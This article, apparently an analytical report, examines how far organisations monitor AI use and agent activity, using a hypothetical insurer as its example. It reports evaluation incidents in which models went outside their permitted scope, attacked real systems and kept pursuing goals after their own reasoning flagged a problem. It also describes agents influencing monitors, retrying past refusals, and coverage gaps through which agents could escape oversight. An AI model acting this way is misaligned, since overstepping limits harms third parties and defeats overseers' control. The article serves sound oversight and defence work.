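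It's odd for a monitor to do so much better with less information, but Li and colleagues had warned that an agent can influence a monitor that reads its text. The result also qualifies OpenAI's confidence in reading an agent's reasoning, which works well when the agent writes that it is cheating but badly when its reasoning concludes that nothing is wrong. The monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident, however, if the model's reasoning hadn't identified the harm. A deployer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate when the verdicts differ, although this would cost more and raise more false alarms.

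### New rules for outside evaluators

Anthropic admitted in August that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The practices it now asks of partners who test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards add several more. Besides the continuous monitoring already described, partners should do the following:

- Run cyber evaluations in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection goes to the model, keep the API keys outside it, and verify this before every evaluation.
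- Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that the task is solvable.
- State in every prompt which targets and actions are in scope.

Evaluations that need internet access are possible, but Anthropic first wants to work out with the partner whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes outside its scope.

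Anthropic also asks partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions of the environment. If a model has read that it has no internet access and then finds some, it may conclude that the internet is fake. An instruction still applies even if somebody has misconfigured the network.

The rule about solvable tasks may help as much as any of the technical rules. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run, but gave it a working command for giving up and promised no penalty, the model abandoned the task every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

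### Containment or alignment?

In its first account, in July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning that the mistake lay mostly in the test's set-up and not in the model's values or judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also stresses that no model had decided to break out. There is a good case for this reading. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. The prompts gave the models false information and didn't specify which systems were off limits. In replays of the Opus 4.7 case, the model acted against the real company in about 69 per cent of runs from the original transcript, but in none after a note from the operator prohibited access. OpenAI similarly found that the instructions and software its customers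 get can reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It now thinks it took the models' statements about their beliefs too much at face value, and that the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When it showed Mythos 5 the results of its tool calls one at a time, without the rest of the session, the model judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the incident it had clearly said so for about 1 per cent. In another experiment, researchers replayed the session and added evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live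 stopped it from using its original route, and in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

Some OpenAI agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, then joined the attack. Others read the same message board and declined to take part. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes a pattern shared by the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, in which a model keeps pursuing its goal after its own reasoning has flagged a problem. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal view published in Planned Obsolescence, one of METR's investigators calls the attack a major warning shot.

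The strongest evidence that the choice of model affects how often agents exceed their limits comes from tests in which different models faced similar conditions. In AISI's evaluation, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in real use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also did harm only when they said, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

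Both readings seem correct for the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. A sealed environment would have prevented the damage, and a model that stopped when it ran into a limit often would have too. The containment reading fits AISI's case less well, because the connection was open on purpose. AISI's case is probably the closest to the insurer's, since a claims agent that emails claimants also needs a real connection to the outside world.

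Training can apparently change how a model responds to limits. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and on those tasks it rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It released a version trained without them, partly because its employees found that version more usable and partly because it suspected that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, it rated biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. A version trained on more tasks of this kind scored about 2.8, and the released model scored about 4.1.

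## How can coverage be measured and proved?

Anthropic could find its four incidents months later because it had kept the transcripts. A search of transcripts can't find a run that left no transcript, and monitoring logs have the same limit. If the insurer's gateway logged 900 calls yesterday, the log would look the same whether staff and software made 900 calls in all or 2,000. Coverage is the share of all calls that were logged, so the insurer also needs the total, which has to come from other records.

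### Records from outside the gateway

The easiest first check is to compare the gateway's log with the provider's billing and usage data. Suppose the gateway logged 27,000 calls last month, and the provider's usage report for the insurer's account shows 30,000. About 3,000 calls seem to have bypassed the gateway, so coverage of that account is about 90 per cent. If the report breaks usage down by key, the insurer can find out which key was used for the extra calls.

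The two totals can agree even when some calls bypass the gateway, because the two records count different things. A gateway may answer a repeated question from stored answers, which adds a log entry but no request at the provider. If 500 stored answers offset 500 direct calls, the totals agree and the direct calls may go unnoticed. Matching calls one by one is safer, using the identifier that providers commonly attach to each response. If the provider supplies only totals, the insurer can at least compare them by key and by hour.

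The bill covers only the insurer's own account, so other routes need other records.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's bill | Direct calls with the company's keys | Personal accounts; models on private hardware |
| Network logs | Connections from office machines to AI services, whatever the account | Private phones; AI features inside permitted software |
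| Expense records | Subscriptions that staff claimed back | Free tools; tools that staff paid for themselves |
| Claims database and payment system logs | Reads and payments with no matching entry at the monitor | Whatever happens to the data afterwards |

The last row is the most useful for agents. If the payment system shows 512 payments from the claims agent's account but the monitor approved only 509, somebody should investigate the other three. The database's own log would have shown the 300 file reads that the coding agent's script made under a single approved tool call.

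The insurer can also send test calls down the routes it knows about, each containing a unique, harmless phrase, and search the log for those phrases. If 100 test calls all appear, the log could still be missing up to about 3 per cent of calls on that route, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To support a claim that the log captures 99.9 per cent of calls, the insurer would need about 3,000 test calls, all of them logged. A program can easily send that many, but only down routes that somebody has thought of, and in February 2026 Anthropic had not thought of its human-feedback platforms.

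### Estimating the tools on nobody's list

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake, and it also works on lists. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If half the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

Suppose the insurer's expense records show 120 AI tools, its network logs show 200, and 80 tools appear in both. The network logs therefore include two-thirds of the tools in the expense records. If they include two-thirds of all tools, there must be 300. In general, with n₁ tools on one list, n₂ on the other and m on both, the estimate is

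N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 120 × 200 / 80 = 300.

The two lists together contain 120 + 200 − 80 = 240 different tools, so an estimated 60 are on neither.

Chance alone would make the total uncertain by about 30 either way. False assumptions can cause much larger errors. The most important assumption is independence, which means that a tool on one list is no more or less likely than any other tool to be on the other list. Popular tools break this assumption, because the more people use a tool, the more likely it is to appear on both lists. The table shows a case that would give the insurer the same lists.

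| Kind of tool | True number | In expense records | In network logs | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Niche | 360 | 60 | 120 | 20 |
| All | 440 | 120 | 200 | 80 |

The lists are independent within each group. For example, a sixth of the niche tools are in the expense records and a third are in the network logs, so an eighteenth, or 20 tools, are in both. But applying the formula to the bottom row still gives 300 tools when the true number is 440, so the insurer would be unaware of 200 tools, not the 60 that this estimate implies.

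The estimate can also be too high. If the expense records list a vendor's name and the network logs list a product's web address, someone may fail to match 20 of the 80 shared tools. The overlap then appears to be 60, and the estimate rises to 400. The same error would occur if the staff who buy tools mostly use them at home, away from the office network. The two lists should also cover the same period, because a tool that staff dropped in March can't appear in the network logs for June.

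The formula leaves out tools that have no chance of appearing on either list, such as a free chatbot that staff use only on their own phones, so I think 60 is more likely too low than too high. The insurer could improve the estimate by calculating it separately for each department, or by adding a third list, such as an anonymous staff survey, to help test whether the first two are independent. Even a perfect estimate would count tools rather than calls, and one unseen tool might handle more calls than the other 59 combined.

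### From coverage to harm caught

Suppose the insurer has established that its coverage is 99.9 per cent, and its monitor has a recall of 90 per cent. If harmful calls are as common on unmonitored routes as on monitored ones, the insurer catches 0.999 × 0.9, or about 90 per cent, of all harmful calls.

Harmful calls may be more common on unmonitored routes than on monitored ones. If 30 per cent of the insurer's harmful calls use unmonitored routes, a monitor that catches 90 per cent of the harmful calls passing through it catches only 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 per cent, of the total, although coverage is still 99.9 per cent. In a million calls, of which 100 are harmful, 1,000 would bypass the monitor and 30 of those would be harmful. A call on an unmonitored route would then be about 430 times as likely to be harmful as one on a monitored route. Such a large difference could arise because a person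 with a stolen key or something to hide has a reason to prefer an unmonitored route. A perfect monitor would raise the share caught from 63 to 70 per cent, while closing the unmonitored routes and keeping the existing monitor would raise it to 90 per cent.

A company that reviews a random sample of its calls needs another formula. If it samples a share s of calls, the chance that it samples at least one from an episode of n calls is

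1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If 0.2 per cent of calls are sampled, the rate Anthropic reported for some of its internal traffic, an episode of 100 calls has an 18 per cent chance of being sampled at least once, and one of 1,000 calls has an 86 per cent chance. An episode needs about 1,500 calls to reach 95 per cent.

The chance of catching anything is lower than these figures. If only five of the 1,000 calls would look suspicious to a reviewer, the sample has a 1 per cent chance of including any of them, and the reviewer might still misjudge it. However, one sampled prompt from an agent can reveal much of its earlier work. The formula also assumes that the company samples each call separately. If it samples whole sessions instead, a session of 1,000 calls has only a 0.2 per cent chance of being selected, but the reviewer can then read all of it.

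### How Anthropic's search grew

Anthropic's first search for its own incidents covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The selection left out a set of runs with internet access, including the one behind the fourth incident. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on AI agents for the search because it had many transcripts and wanted to disclose any incidents quickly.

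If Anthropic had calculated coverage by dividing the runs it checked by the runs on its list, the result would have been 100 per cent. But it based the list on its beliefs about which runs could reach the internet, and the incidents happened because such beliefs were wrong.

The next search started from about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as the previous one. These included all transcripts from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and the logs of agents that other agents had started. A first scan looked for signs such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and passed about 2 per cent of the transcripts to Claude, which found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe.

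Finding all four incidents again is reassuring, but it is a small test. A search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, so they weren't a fair sample of the incidents the search might have missed. Capture-recapture gives an estimated total of four, with none unseen, because the early search found three incidents, the later one found four, and three were in both. This estimate is also weak evidence, because the two searches were hardly independent and the numbers are tiny.

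Network logs could have provided a separate check, because internet connections pass through network equipment whether or not anybody saves the transcript. Anthropic wrote in July that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive on 2 September, the US congressman Greg Casar asked whether anyone had collected network logs from these environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. Casar (2026) also complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident later that month.

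### What an outsider can check

Financial auditors have long had to look for missing records. To check that the sales in a company's ledger are real, they pick entries from the ledger and look for the delivery notes. To check that the ledger is complete, they start with the delivery notes and look for the entries. An auditor who only picks calls from the insurer's gateway log is checking that the logged calls are real, not that the log is complete. To test coverage, the auditor should pick payments from the payment system, or laptops from the equipment register, and try to trace their AI use to the log.

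People outside an AI company usually have much less information about its monitoring. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, concludes that outsiders can't judge how well monitoring works at Anthropic or OpenAI from what the two companies publish. GovAI knows of no other company that has published anything on its offline monitoring. The group recommends that companies report the fraction of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment, the time between an attack and its detection, and the share of simulated attacks that get through every filter and reach a human reviewer.

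Such figures would still come from the company. Outside reviewers can check them only as far as their access allows. METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports mainly from documents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but did neither.

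A review of documents can find errors in an argument, and sometimes in the evidence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim, in its February report, that none of 16 surveyed employees believed its model met a certain threshold. In correspondence, METR learned that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. But reviewers who work from a company's documents can't discover a server that the documents leave out.

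*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week examination of how much of OpenAI's agent activity the company monitored. It was carried out by two outsiders, one each from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI let them read its internal codebase and documentation, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

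Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, reports an estimate that 99.2 per cent of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For all agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models, the estimate was between 75 and 94 per cent, which leaves 6 to 25 per cent outside the system. This broader estimate covers models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI's own figure of 99.9 per cent counted only coding traffic, so nobody could have used it to work out the size of this gap.

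Eligible traffic can also go unmonitored. METR estimates that a fault, which OpenAI has since repaired, left about 10 per cent of eligible Codex traffic unread from May to July. That would bring actual coverage of Codex down to roughly 89 per cent.

Even a review like this becomes outdated. Rein and Kaufman looked at the system as it was on and before 21 July, and didn't evaluate the changes OpenAI was already making. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in late October, lists audits of current internal traffic among the ways the company evaluates its monitoring. Such audits can be more up to date than an outside review, but they again rely on the company to check itself.

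If a company gives reviewers only the transcripts it thinks are relevant, they will miss any relevant ones it wrongly left out. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents covers transcripts from beyond the period when the incidents occurred. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. In October, Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

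The public still has to take much of this on trust. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, AI companies shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally, then approved what METR could disclose. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which covers the speed of research rather than monitoring. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions. Companies have good reasons for some secrecy about monitoring, since a detailed list of gaps would help anyone who wanted to exploit them. But readers then can't redo the calculation, and have to judge the reviewer's competence and independence instead.

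### Proof that a check ran

Cryptography can replace some of this trust. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area where a program can run without the machine's owner reading or changing it. When the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of its code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The hardware can then sign a statement that includes the fingerprint, a process called attestation.

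*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses attestation to prove that a particular check ran on a particular exchange. A wrapper program *f* contains a published guardrail *g*, the check itself, and runs the developer's private agent inside the sealed area. All the agent's inputs and outputs go through *f*. When a user sends an input *x* and the agent produces a response *r*, the hardware signs a document σ that contains the fingerprint of *f* and the value

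d = Hash(x, r).

The user checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of the published program, and recomputes d from the input and the response. If someone has changed a word of either, the values won't match. The system produces a new document for every input, so a developer can't reuse an old one for a different exchange.

If the insurer adopted this for its claims assistant, a regulator could confirm that the published check had run on a given letter and summary, without seeing the assistant's private instructions. The regulator would have to trust the maker of the processor. Attestation proves only that the check ran, so the check might still have misjudged the letter.

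A valid document establishes that one call was checked. It doesn't prove anything about other calls, so no number of valid documents can prove that every call was checked. Suppose the insurer shows the regulator 900 valid documents, but a developer made another 100 calls from a different machine with a different key. Those 100 calls produced no documents, and the 900 are still valid.

Tamper-evident logs have the same gap. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents, describes logs of this kind that record agents' actions and credential use across several organisations. In a common design, each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so an investigator can tell if someone has deleted or altered an earlier entry. But the chain stays intact if a call was never logged. The survey also covers SVIP, a method for proving that a specific model produced a specific output.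 SVIP could help the insurer check that its provider hasn't substituted a cheaper model, but it wouldn't reveal calls to other providers.

Attestation is much more useful when the receiving system requires it. The insurer could configure its claims database to release files only to a program that proves it is the approved gateway. If there were no other way to read the database, the insurer would have complete coverage of reads from it. This applies Anderson's requirement, using a cryptographic proof instead of a permission table.

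A provider could similarly refuse any call on the insurer's account that didn't come from the attested gateway. Nobody can refuse calls to an open-weight model on a private laptop. An AI company trying to prove that its own model received no unmonitored calls would have to account for every copy of the weights and for the activity of every processor able to run one, which is a far larger job than signing individual responses.

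### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging and monitoring of high-risk AI systems, which are those used for certain listed purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring, and those that form part of certain regulated products. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

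| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system so that it can automatically record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring its operation |
| 19 and 26(6) | Provider and deployer | Keep the automatic logs that are under their control, generally for at least six months |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system's operation according to the provider's instructions, and report risks and serious incidents |
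| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them |

None of these articles requires complete coverage. They apply to one system at a time, so a company can comply for each of its high-risk systems and still not know how much AI its staff use elsewhere. Article 12 covers the recording of relevant events and doesn't require an authorisation check before each action. The Act sets no minimum percentage of coverage, and the duty to keep logs applies only to logs the company controls.

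The duties might not cover the system the insurer worries about most. The Act's list includes AI for assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not AI for handling claims. The insurer's pricing model could therefore be high-risk while its claims agent, which can send money, is not.

The Next Web points out that a company's duty to report an incident begins only when the company knows about it, and that Anthropic's search showed how much work it can take to find out. The minimum period for keeping logs may also be too short for incidents discovered late. Anthropic found its January incident in August, by which time a company that deleted transcripts after six months would no longer have had the relevant ones.

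## Is monitoring everything worth its costs?

A company that keeps its logs longer can investigate older incidents, but it also has more private text to protect and more to review. So people who agree that AI use needs oversight can still disagree about how much of it to monitor.

### Three answers

Checking every call makes sense because nobody knows in advance which calls will cause harm. A small unmonitored share of calls can account for much of the harm, and the evaluation incidents that made Anthropic raise its risk estimate occurred in traffic that it sampled at 0.2 per cent. A rule without exceptions is also easier to test. If every call must be logged, any missing call is a fault, whereas a company that allows exceptions has to check whether somebody approved each omission.

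Supporters of sampling by risk reply that careful review is expensive and most use is harmless. Suppose the insurer makes 100,000 calls a day, of which 100 are harmful, and can afford to review 1,000 in detail. A random sample would contain about one harmful call. If 80 of the harmful calls come from the payment agent, which makes 2,000 calls a day, reviewing half of that agent's calls would find about 40. Even if the insurer has guessed badly and only 10 come from that agent, it would find about five. But it would have no chance of finding the other 90, and its results would not reveal the mistake. If it moved 100 of the reviews to a random sample of all other calls, it would find one of the 90 about every eleven days.

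A third group would rather limit what models can reach. An agent with no payment tool can't pay a false claim, even if a letter deceives it. Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles call this idea least privilege, meaning that each user and program gets only the access its job requires. Such limits still work when a monitor misjudges a call, and enforcing them doesn't require anyone to read the staff's prompts. But they need maintenance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. The claims agent also has to email claimants, so the insurer can't remove every dangerous tool.

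### Computing and delay

A simple check on each action is fairly cheap. Claude Code's monitor, Auto Mode, uses a small number of extra tokens per tool call, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for these tokens in August. Monitors that process more text cost more to run. The one in Kairos raised token use by 17.7 per cent in ordinary runs.

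The cost rises quickly if the monitor rereads the whole conversation before every step. Suppose an agent makes 40 model calls, each of which adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. An inline monitor that rereads everything each time processes

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 1,640,000 tokens.

An offline monitor that reads the finished transcript once processes 80,000, about a twentieth as many. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which narrows the gap in cost. Inline checks also take time. At half a second each, 300 checks add two and a half minutes, which hardly matters overnight but may annoy a handler waiting for an answer.

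The best remedy is probably to use a fast check on every action and a slower, more capable model only for the doubtful ones. The slower model then never reviews harmful actions that the fast check wrongly passes, so the insurer still needs to send it a random sample of the actions that the fast check passes.

### False alarms

In the earlier example, the firewall stopped 60 of the insurer's harmless calls each day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take someone five hours.

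Auto Mode avoids much of this work by returning the refusal to the agent, which usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. A mistaken refusal therefore often means only that the agent has to try again. Auto Mode resumes asking the user for approvals only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10 per cent of sessions include a refusal, though Anthropic doesn't report how many of those refusals were mistaken.

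A second attempt also gives a badly behaved agent another chance to get past the monitor, and Mythos 5 often made such attempts in Anthropic's reruns.

### Prompts that people accept by habit

When people are asked to approve each action, they stop paying attention. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all commands if nearly all were harmless.

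An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one that asked to run a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto Mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

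The testers caught only six commands that Auto Mode missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, and 110 would still have got through.

Anthropic sells the product that did well here, and the testers had less at stake than developers working on their own systems. But developers seem to find the prompts tiresome in real work too. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and almost half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt.

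People may do better when asked fewer, more meaningful questions. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve, although they presumably reject some for being poor rather than dangerous. The insurer could leave routine actions to a monitor and ask a handler only about large payments, with the payee, the amount and the claim on one screen.

Even then, the monitor would still make mistakes. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Auto Mode with synthetic attacks designed to find its weaknesses. Auto Mode missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes to production systems, which is sensible only if those reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

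### Reading what employees write

Staff write to chatbots about personal matters, such as an illness or a dispute with a manager. A gateway that logs every prompt records these messages along with those about work.

In the European Union, an employer that logs prompts processes its employees' personal data and needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU's data protection authorities wrote in their *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* that consent is rarely a valid basis, because employees can seldom refuse freely. Employers more often rely on their legitimate interests, which requires the monitoring to be necessary and proportionate.

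The European Court of Human Rights set out similar tests in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A Romanian company had dismissed an engineer after reading his messages on an account he had opened for work, including messages to his brother and his fiancée. The court found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights. It said the national courts should have considered whether the employer had told him about the monitoring in advance, how extensive it was, what justified it and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. The court also said reading the content of messages needs a stronger justification than recording that someone sent them.

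These tests don't bar the insurer from using a gateway, but they make it hard to justify keeping every prompt indefinitely in case it proves useful. American employers generally have more freedom. New York, for example, requires them to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring but doesn't require the monitoring to be proportionate.

The insurer can reduce the intrusion by having software check each prompt as it arrives, storing the full text only briefly, and letting a person read it only after an alert and with a second person's approval. It should keep the text away from line managers. The EU's AI Act classifies systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk, so using the alerts to rate handlers could make the monitor subject to its rules for high-risk systems.

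Deleting logs quickly makes it harder to discover old incidents, such as Anthropic's from January. Staff who feel watched may also switch to their personal phones. And the logs contain claimants' medical details, which the insurer has to protect even if every handler is happy to be monitored.

The objection is much weaker for AI agents, because a record of the files an agent opened and the payments it made contains relatively little about any employee. The insurer can therefore justify logging all of its agents' actions more easily than keeping all of its staff's prompts.

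The authorities also argue in their opinion that preventing misuse deserves more weight than detecting it, which favours limits on access. If the claims assistant can't open a handler's own insurance file, nobody needs to read prompts to check whether a colleague has looked at it.

### The dispute over 30 days

Anthropic's business customers have had a similar argument with Anthropic. Under zero data retention, a provider keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring customers with this arrangement to accept 30 days of retention to use its most capable models.

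Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the model's safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also look harmless one request at a time. Only a small group of approved staff can read conversations, and only those that Anthropic's systems flag for potential serious harm or that a customer asks it to examine. Their tools prevent copying, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it needs them for a safety investigation or is legally required to keep them.

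Many customers accepted the security argument but still had difficulty with the rule. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some must strictly limit who may see legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports. A customer that gives another company custody of its data may also have to notify its own customers and change contracts. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. The company wrote in its August Risk Report that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

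OpenAI didn't follow. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, agrees that serious risks may appear only across several interactions. But it proposes that automated systems look for patterns in data that the customer controls and send OpenAI only a narrow signal. Anthropic then announced its own compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers.

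| Arrangement | Who holds the text | Who can read flagged text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic, or in some cases the cloud platform | A small group of approved Anthropic staff |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI in a form that only the customer can decrypt | The customer's staff; OpenAI receives the type and severity of the alert |

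*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that by late November, enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The 30-day rule remains the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that eligible customers can use the Fable models for their own internal applications with no retention until the new system is ready for them.

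Customer-held storage is the best compromise so far, but it leaves several problems. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that a mandatory copy still exists wherever it is stored. A thief could steal that copy, a court could order the customer to produce it, and the customer has to pay for the storage. Anthropic sends the alerts to the customer, which works well against a stolen key but less well if the customer's own managers are behind the misuse, although real-time classifiers still apply. An attack spread across several customers may also be harder to recognise when each holds its own records. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate.

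### The checkpoint as a target

A gateway has to read text to check it, and it needs a credential to call the provider. Someone who breaks into the gateway can therefore read the insurer's prompts and use its access to the models.

LiteLLM is open-source gateway software that lets programs call many providers' models in the same way. In 2026 attackers twice distributed malicious versions of it through PyPI, a public library of Python software. The March versions collected API keys, cloud credentials and database passwords from computers that installed them, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM's incident reports describe a second compromise in October, in which the project's own release system built, signed and published the malicious version.

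| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | LiteLLM believes that the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used in its release process | In May, LiteLLM accidentally published a key; it removed the file but didn't revoke the key |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes | About two hours |
| Who escaped | Users of LiteLLM's cloud service and its official container image | Customers on the private enterprise release |
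| Repair | New credentials, an outside forensic team and a rebuilt release process | A new signing key, then signing without a stored key |

It is unclear how long the malicious LiteLLM release was available in March. NHS Digital says it was quarantined almost three hours after upload, but LiteLLM warned anyone who had installed the software up to 16:00, more than five hours after upload. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) counts more than 2,500 affected organisations, but its summary is AI-generated, so the figure needs better support.

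The security company Wiz said that people and automated systems downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times in October (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). There were probably fewer victims than downloads, because one company's automated builds can download the same version many times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to find out which AI models the credentials gave access to.

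LiteLLM had strengthened its release process after March and begun signing its container images. No one could have detected the problem in October by checking the signatures, because they show that a release came from LiteLLM's system but not that the system was free of intruders. Signing without a stored key removes one thing an attacker could steal, but it doesn't show that the system is free of intruders either.

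A gateway's monitoring features can leak secrets too. In March, LiteLLM reported a separate bug in which content-check logs could include callers' API keys in plain text, readable by administrators with access to those logs. The gateway's reliability also matters once everything depends on it. In April, some customers' LiteLLM gateways went down completely when their database was briefly unavailable.

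The insurer can limit the damage by installing only versions it has approved and waiting a few days before adopting a new one, since both malicious releases disappeared within hours. It can give the gateway short-lived credentials and block its connections to everything except approved providers and the few internal systems it needs. It can also store the logs on a separate machine, so that a break-in at the gateway doesn't expose months of old prompts.

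Waiting before each update also delays urgent security fixes, so somebody has to decide which ones can't wait. Even with these measures, an attacker who controls the gateway can read whatever passes through it while they control it.

### Opening encrypted connections

The claims assistant is designed to send its text to the gateway, whereas the proxy that enforces tenant restrictions decrypts traffic between a laptop and an outside website. The proxy presents its own certificate to the laptop, which accepts it because the insurer has installed the proxy's credentials there. The proxy then makes a second encrypted connection to the website. The browser can no longer check the website's certificate itself, so the handler depends on the proxy to check it properly.

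In *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (2017), Zakir Durumeric and colleagues measured how often this happens. A browser sends a website its name and version, and it also sets up encryption in a characteristic way. If a connection is labeled as Firefox but doesn't set up encryption as Firefox does, some other program has probably opened it. The researchers applied this test to nearly eight billion connections.

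| Where they measured | Connections intercepted | Intercepted connections that became less secure |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 97% |
| Popular shopping sites | 6.2% | 32% |
| Cloudflare, a content delivery network | 10.9% | 54% |

The interception came from antivirus programs and company proxies, and nearly all the products the researchers examined made connections less secure. Louis Waked, Mohammad Mannan and Amr Youssef later found similar faults when they tested 13 network appliances for *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances* (2020). Four did not validate websites' certificates at all, and 11 accepted certificates signed with MD5, an obsolete method that attackers can exploit to forge certificates.

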